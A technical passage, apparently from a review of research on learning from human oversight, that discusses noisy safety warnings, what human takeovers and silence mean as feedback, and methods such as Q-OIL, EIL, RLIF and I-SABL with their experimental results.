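At the 50% rate, the average safety score was 15% below the score without noise, but the games differed widely. Two were unaffected at every noise level, and the box game's score fell by 19%. In a game where a supervisor is sometimes absent, the score fell by 59% once the false-alarm rate reached 20%. Some of that fall may be chance, because three runs of this game without false alarms scored from 17 to 41, and the score under noise was also 17. A boat-racing game had very poor results at a rate of 5% but recovered at higher rates. Gallego suggests that a few false alarms misled the model, but that it became suspicious when there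 were many.

Some agents wrote their own filter into the rules, which treats an action as dangerous only if it triggers a warning in at least two episodes at the same position. This works because the false alarms are random. If a safe action has a 10% chance of a false alarm and the agent takes it in three episodes, the chance of two or more warnings is under 3%, while a dangerous action triggers one every time. At a false-alarm rate of 50%, the same filter would wrongly mark half of all safe actions as dangerous, so the agent would need more repetitions or a stricter rule. Even at that rate, a safe action has only about a 0.2% chance of triggering a warning in all of nine episodes.

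Such a filter does not remove systematic mismatches, because they recur for the same action in the same place. If warnings came from an expert who always overtakes, the agent's rule would classify waiting behind the lorry as dangerous after two episodes. A 50% rate of random false warnings can therefore do less damage than a much lower rate of mismatches that always fall on the same safe actions.

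Gallego tested only false warnings. He expects missing warnings to cause more trouble, because a danger that never triggers a warning gives the agent no inconsistency to notice.

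## What human overseers' interventions and silence mean

A person who supervises an agent also gives one bit of feedback at each step, by taking over or by doing nothing. The simulated studies treat a takeover as proof that the agent's last action was unacceptable, and silence as approval. This was true of their oracles by construction. But a person may also take over because the agent is slow or they prefer another method, and may stay silent because they missed a danger.

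### When people step in

*Q-OIL* compared these assumptions with the behaviour of real overseers. Eight people with experience operating robots remotely each supervised a simulated robot arm as it learned three manipulation tasks. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 recorded steps, about 40,000 of them under human control.

To judge the actions, the researchers trained a strong reference policy for each task and used its value estimates. The robot received a reward only when it succeeded, and the reward counted for less the longer it took. A state's value therefore shows how quickly the robot could finish the task from there.

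Takeovers tended to follow a stretch in which the value had levelled off or fallen over the last few steps, and this was true of every participant and every task. The robot's actions were about as good at the moment of a takeover as at other times, measured as a share of the best action's value, which suggests that people were reacting to the lack of recent progress rather than to bad actions. However, the paper's appendix describes the participants as intervening when they judged the robot unsuccessful or too slow to progress. If they were also instructed to do this, the result partly shows that they followed their instructions.

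The finding matters for the car behind the lorry because waiting is safe but makes little progress. An overseer who watches for stalls may take control and pass the lorry, which would then count as proof that waiting was unacceptable. The same overseer might say nothing when the car pulls out quickly before a blind bend.

The participants' corrections were often poor. About 30% of takeovers left the robot further from success than before. The researchers also divided the number of steps needed to finish after an action by the number needed after the best action. This ratio averaged 1.91 for human demonstrations and 3.16 for corrections, though some of the gap may reflect the awkward positions in which people took over.

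Depending on the participant, the human's action had a higher value than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections. In the other 30% to 48%, the robot's action was at least as good by this measure. A safety predictor that labelled every corrected action unacceptable would reject these actions too.

Some corrections also followed a different but workable plan. By the end of training, the robot succeeded about as often as the people did, yet it preferred different actions in the states where they had corrected it. *Q-OIL* attributes this to tasks having several solutions, such as grasping an object from the left or the right. A person who takes over to grasp from the other side creates an action mismatch, which the data record as a correction.

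### A model based on progress

*Q-OIL* turns the finding about timing into a simple model of the overseer. If V(s_t) is the value of the current state and V(s_{t−k}) the value k steps earlier, the probability of a takeover is

α if V(s_t) − V(s_{t−k}) < δ, and β otherwise.

The fitted settings are k = 9, δ = −0.158, α = 0.599 and β = 0.377. Suppose the value was 0.60 nine steps ago. If it is now 0.40, it has fallen by 0.20, and the model gives a takeover probability of about 60%. If it is now 0.50, the fall is too small to count, and the probability is about 38%. Because δ is negative, a robot that stands still does not count as stalled. The two probabilities are fairly close, so under this model a takeover raises the odds of a recent setback by a factor of only 1.6.

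On data not used to fit the progress-based model, people intervened in 17.5% of the cases where it predicted a takeover, and it predicted 61% of their interventions. A model based only on the quality of the current action scored 11.4% and 45%, and random guessing at the human intervention rate scored 8.4% on both measures. Progress is therefore the better predictor, but most human takeovers remain hard to predict.

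The model did better as a stand-in for people in comparisons between learning algorithms. Four people supervised six algorithms on two simulated tasks, and the researchers ranked the algorithms by their final success rates. The progress model reproduced the human ranking exactly (rank correlation 1.0), and the two rival models matched the human ranking less closely. A random ordering would match perfectly 1 time in 720, but the human ranking comes from only four people and doesn't show how much the algorithms' success rates differed.

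This result weakens the case for corrections in Catcher and Flappy Bird, because the overseers there judged each action by its value loss, much like the rival model that predicted people poorly. A lenient simulated oracle's corrections clustered around the point where danger begins, but corrections from people may not.

### Using takeovers as guidance

The learning method in *Q-OIL* gives the robot a small bonus for actions taken during a takeover, which encourages it to explore what the human tried. It does not treat corrections as exact targets, because they are often poor. As the robot improves and people intervene less, the bonus affects a shrinking share of the data, and the task reward determines the robot's final behaviour.

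The bonus needs careful handling, because value learning passes rewards back to earlier steps. A robot that got stuck and was then rescued could learn that getting stuck leads to a bonus. To prevent this, the method trains two value estimates. One, Q_task, uses only the task reward. The other, which guides the policy, aims at

task reward + bonus + γ × Q_task(next state, next action).

The bonus therefore raises the value of the human's action but not the value of the steps that led to the takeover. A separate term nudges the policy towards the corrections.

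On three tasks with a real robot arm and one supervisor, the method achieved success rates 10–50% higher than competing methods, with almost 30% less human effort. In a two-armed task, putting a bottle into a backpack's side pocket, it succeeded in 50% of attempts, while a method that combined ordinary reinforcement learning with copying corrections succeeded in none.

The method never checks whether the robot's action was wrong, so a needless takeover does limited harm, but the method also produces no labels for a safety predictor. The tasks rewarded success and did not record hazards, so the data cannot show how reliably people step in before an accident.

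### Silence as "good enough"

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, treat silence as evidence that the robot's behaviour is good enough. They assume that a person does not interfere while the robot stays within a set of acceptable state-action pairs, even if the person would have acted differently. As soon as the robot leaves this set, the person takes over and brings it back. Under this assumption, if the overseer lets the car wait behind the lorry, we can infer that waiting is acceptable, which we could not infer from a demonstration of overtaking.

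The method, EIL, learns a cost score K(s,a), on which lower is better and 0 separates good enough from bad. The feedback places three constraints on it:

- K(s,a) ≤ 0 for the robot's actions while the human is silent, except just before a takeover.
- K(s,a) > 0 for the robot's last few actions before a takeover.
- K(s,b) < K(s,a) during a takeover, where b is the human's action and a is any other action.

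Training minimises the total violation of these constraints, and the robot takes the action with the lowest score. The third constraint ranks the human's action first even if another was just as good. But it does not require the alternatives to score above 0, so they can still count as good enough.

EIL requires a guess about how long before the takeover the trouble began. For a one-tenth-scale model car, Spencer and colleagues marked the last 15 steps as bad, which is as far ahead as the car plans and usually much longer than a person needs to react. If a run lasts 60 steps before the takeover, the first 45 count as good enough. If the mistake came only 5 steps before the takeover, 10 harmless steps are labelled bad, and if it came 25 steps before, the mistake itself counts as good enough.

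In simulation, EIL learned from fewer samples than methods that only copied the expert. But on the physical car, at a sharp corner with one human supervisor, EIL needed 1,120 steps, 311 of them under human control, before it consistently avoided collisions. HG-DAgger, which learns only from the human's actions during takeovers, needed 560 steps, 223 of them under human control, but its final steering was much jerkier, with a score of 0.0217 against 0.0135 for EIL and 0.0114 for the human. Takeovers consist largely of abrupt rescues, and HG-DAgger had no examples of the smooth driving that the supervisor had accepted without intervening.

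The supervisor was told to intervene as consistently as possible, based on collisions and jerky steering, so intervention and silence both had an agreed meaning before the experiment began. EIL's success at one corner is weak evidence for the method in general, because it almost always failed in Cai and colleagues' later driving test.

### Penalising the step before a takeover

RLIF takes its only reward from the overseer's decision to intervene. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, give the robot −1 for the step just before an intervention and 0 for every other step. The robot then learns the policy with the highest expected total,

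r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where r_t is the reward at step t. In other words, it tries to avoid being interrupted. It can use the human's actions as experience but has no obligation to copy them. Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision. The car should learn to stay out of such situations, and copying the emergency stop would not teach it that.

RLIF does not need a fixed window like EIL's 15 steps, because reinforcement learning carries the penalty back to earlier steps. If a different action earlier would avoid the interruption, the robot can learn to prefer it. This helps when overseers react late, but not when their interventions are unrelated to the quality of the robot's behaviour.

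Most of the experiments used simulated experts, which intervened with high probability when a reference value function gave the expert's action a value more than a margin δ above that of the robot's action. The value function could be much better than the expert's own policy, just as a passenger who cannot drive well may still recognise bad driving. The table shows the results with the weakest experts, scaled so that a reference expert scores 100. In the random version, the interventions came at arbitrary moments.

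| Task | Expert's own score | RLIF, value-based timing | RLIF, random timing | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen with a robotic hand | About 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Two-legged walking | About 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| One-legged hopping | About 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

Good timing mattered a lot in the first two tasks. In hopping, even random interventions led to a fairly high score, although results varied widely between runs. With a human operator, a real robot arm learned to insert a peg in every test attempt after about 20 minutes, and to unfold a cloth in 95% of attempts.

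The theory behind RLIF shows what a tolerant overseer costs. Let a policy's shortfall be the difference between its expected return and that of the best policy. The shortfall of the learned policy is at most

the smaller of the expert's and the reference policy's shortfalls + δε/(1 − γ).

Here ε is the rate at which the learned policy's actions differ from the expert's or from the reference policy's, whichever is larger. With δ = 0.1, ε = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, the last term is 5, and doubling the margin doubles it. The bound applies only if interventions follow the value-gap rule. *Q-OIL* found that people did not follow such a rule closely, and when four people supervised RLIF on two simulated tasks, it failed to learn within 8,000 steps on one and 12,000 on the other. A longer run might have helped, but these results differ greatly from those with simulated overseers.

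The methods attach quite different meanings to the same event.

| Method | Silence | Robot's actions before a takeover | Human's actions | Assumption about timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind-spot corrections | Acceptable | The last one is unacceptable | Replace the robot's | The overseer reacts at once |
| EIL | Good enough | The last few are bad | Better than any alternative | The fault lies within a fixed window |
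| RLIF | Reward of 0 | The last one earns −1 | Experience to learn from | Takeovers follow inferior actions |
| Q-OIL | No bonus | No penalty | Earn a bonus | Takeovers follow poor progress |

Suppose the overseer lets the car wait behind the lorry for a minute, then loses patience and overtakes. EIL labels most of the waiting as acceptable and the end of it as bad. RLIF teaches the car to avoid waits that end in an intervention. Q-OIL makes overtaking more attractive without labelling the wait a mistake.

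### What people mean by silence

Another drawback of takeovers is that people can only use them to express disapproval. When people can also praise an agent, many use silence differently.

Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, asked volunteers to train a cartoon dog to chase rats away. After each action, the volunteers could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing. The researchers sorted 227 training sessions by whether correct actions received explicit feedback more than half the time, and whether incorrect actions did.

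| Style | Correct action | Incorrect action | Sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Usually reward | Usually punishment | 93 |
| Reward-focused | Usually reward | Usually silence | 125 |
| Punishment-focused | Usually silence | Usually punishment | 6 |
| Inactive | Usually silence | Usually silence | 3 |

Silence meant the dog had done something wrong in the most common style. Only six sessions matched the pattern that the simulated studies assume, in which the overseer speaks up about errors and approves everything else by staying silent.

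The mix of styles depends on the setting. Some of the volunteers came from dog-training communities, where trainers often prefer rewards to punishments. In later studies with paid online workers, 446 of 519 sessions were balanced and 59 were reward-focused. Punishment-focused sessions remained rare, at four. The agent's appearance made little difference: 9% to 14% of sessions were reward-focused whether it looked like a dog, a robot, a snake or an arrow. A driver who can only grab the steering wheel may well behave differently, since the controls offer no way to praise the car.

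Loftin and colleagues describe each trainer by two probabilities. The trainer stays silent with probability μ₊ after an action they consider correct, and with probability μ₋ after one they consider incorrect. If they misjudge an action with probability e, the chance of silence is

(1 − e)μ₊ + eμ₋ after a correct action, and

eμ₊ + (1 − e)μ₋ after an incorrect one.

A reward-focused trainer with μ₊ = 0.1, μ₋ = 0.9 and e = 0.05 stays silent after 14% of correct actions and 86% of incorrect ones, so silence is about six times as likely after an incorrect action. Exchanging μ₊ and μ₋ makes it about six times as likely after a correct one. An agent that assumes the wrong style draws the opposite conclusion from every silence, and Loftin and colleagues warn that this can severely degrade learning.

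Their second algorithm, I-SABL, estimates the trainer's style during training. In situations where explicit feedback has already revealed the correct action, it checks how often the trainer was silent about correct and incorrect actions. This works only if the trainer is reasonably consistent, as *Learning Something from Nothing*, an earlier account of the research, also states. The model assumes one correct action per situation, which suits a task where a dog must run towards a rat. If several actions were acceptable, it would count all but one as incorrect.

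People do recognise such alternatives when they judge actions directly. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) compared 26 people with a simulated oracle in the video game Pac-Man. The people and the oracle judged the same recorded games, so coverage could not explain the differences. The oracle used one winning policy and marked actions that matched it as good and all others as bad, which amounts to mismatch labelling. A learning agent then played 1,000 games using each set of judgements. The table gives its average score on two boards.

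| Source of feedback | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Oracle with one winning policy | 444 | 372 |
| People, with no instructions about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means "no mistake" | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means "could do better" | 459 | 410 |

People who were given no instructions about silence improved the score by two to three times as much as the oracle did. Cederborg and colleagues found that the oracle had criticised actions that were part of other winning strategies, while people could approve of them. This is some of the most direct evidence that mismatch labels do harm. The test is imperfect because the oracle also gave no feedback on states it had never visited. The paper's narrow margins of error also understate the differences between people, because the paper counts 30 learning runs from each person's data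 as separate samples.

On average, the participants gave no feedback on 30% of the actions. Treating this silence as approval raised the agent's score, even when the participants had been told that silence would mean "could do better". But the recorded games were better than random play, and an agent that treated every recorded action as good did better than one that treated them all as bad. Treating silence as approval may therefore have helped mainly because most of the actions were good.

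### Strict and lenient people

Strictness has a different effect when the overseer is a person, because the person's standard and attention both affect the labels. Suppose two people each supervise an agent over 1,000 actions, of which 20 are unsafe. The strict one takes over at all 20, and also at 49 safe actions where they would have done something else, so only 29% of the 69 takeovers are at unsafe actions. The lenient one takes over at 12 of the unsafe actions and at no safe ones. All 12 takeovers are correct, but 8 of the 988 actions left alone are unsafe. Treating the lenient overseer's silence as a "safe" label is therefore correct more than 99% of the time, but it mislabels 40% of the unsafe actions.

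Those eight silences can have different causes that produce the same data. The lenient person may have noticed the risks and tolerated them, in which case the labels match that person's standard, though an examiner might object to it. But if the person was looking elsewhere, the labels are wrong by anyone's standard.

Needless takeovers are especially damaging to the version of the Dawid-Skene algorithm that treats a single takeover as proof of a blind spot. If a strict person takes over 5% of the time in a safe situation, the chance of at least one takeover in 20 visits is 64%, so the algorithm would mark about two-thirds of such observations as certain blind spots. With human overseers, it should estimate the rate of needless takeovers instead of fixing it at zero. Reviewing random samples, as with mismatches, could measure this rate and show how many silences occur in risky situations.

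Spencer and colleagues varied the strictness of a simulated overseer and found that EIL learned best when strictness was intermediate. A very strict overseer rarely let the car reach the varied states that would have taught it most, and a very lenient one gave hardly any feedback. In another test, the overseer scored similar-looking situations very differently, so it mislabelled some good states as bad and some bad ones as good. More data did not make up for this, and the car's performance levelled off below what DAgger, which asks the expert about every state, could reach.

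Clearer instructions may make people more consistent, but they can make the results worse. In Cederborg and colleagues' experiment, telling people that silence meant "no mistake" removed most of their advantage over the oracle on one board and all of it on the other. Changing the controls might work better. Cederborg and colleagues cite earlier research in which teachers used the feedback button less for encouragement once they had a separate button for it. An overseer could have separate controls for "this is dangerous" and "I would do it differently", though none of these studies tried this.
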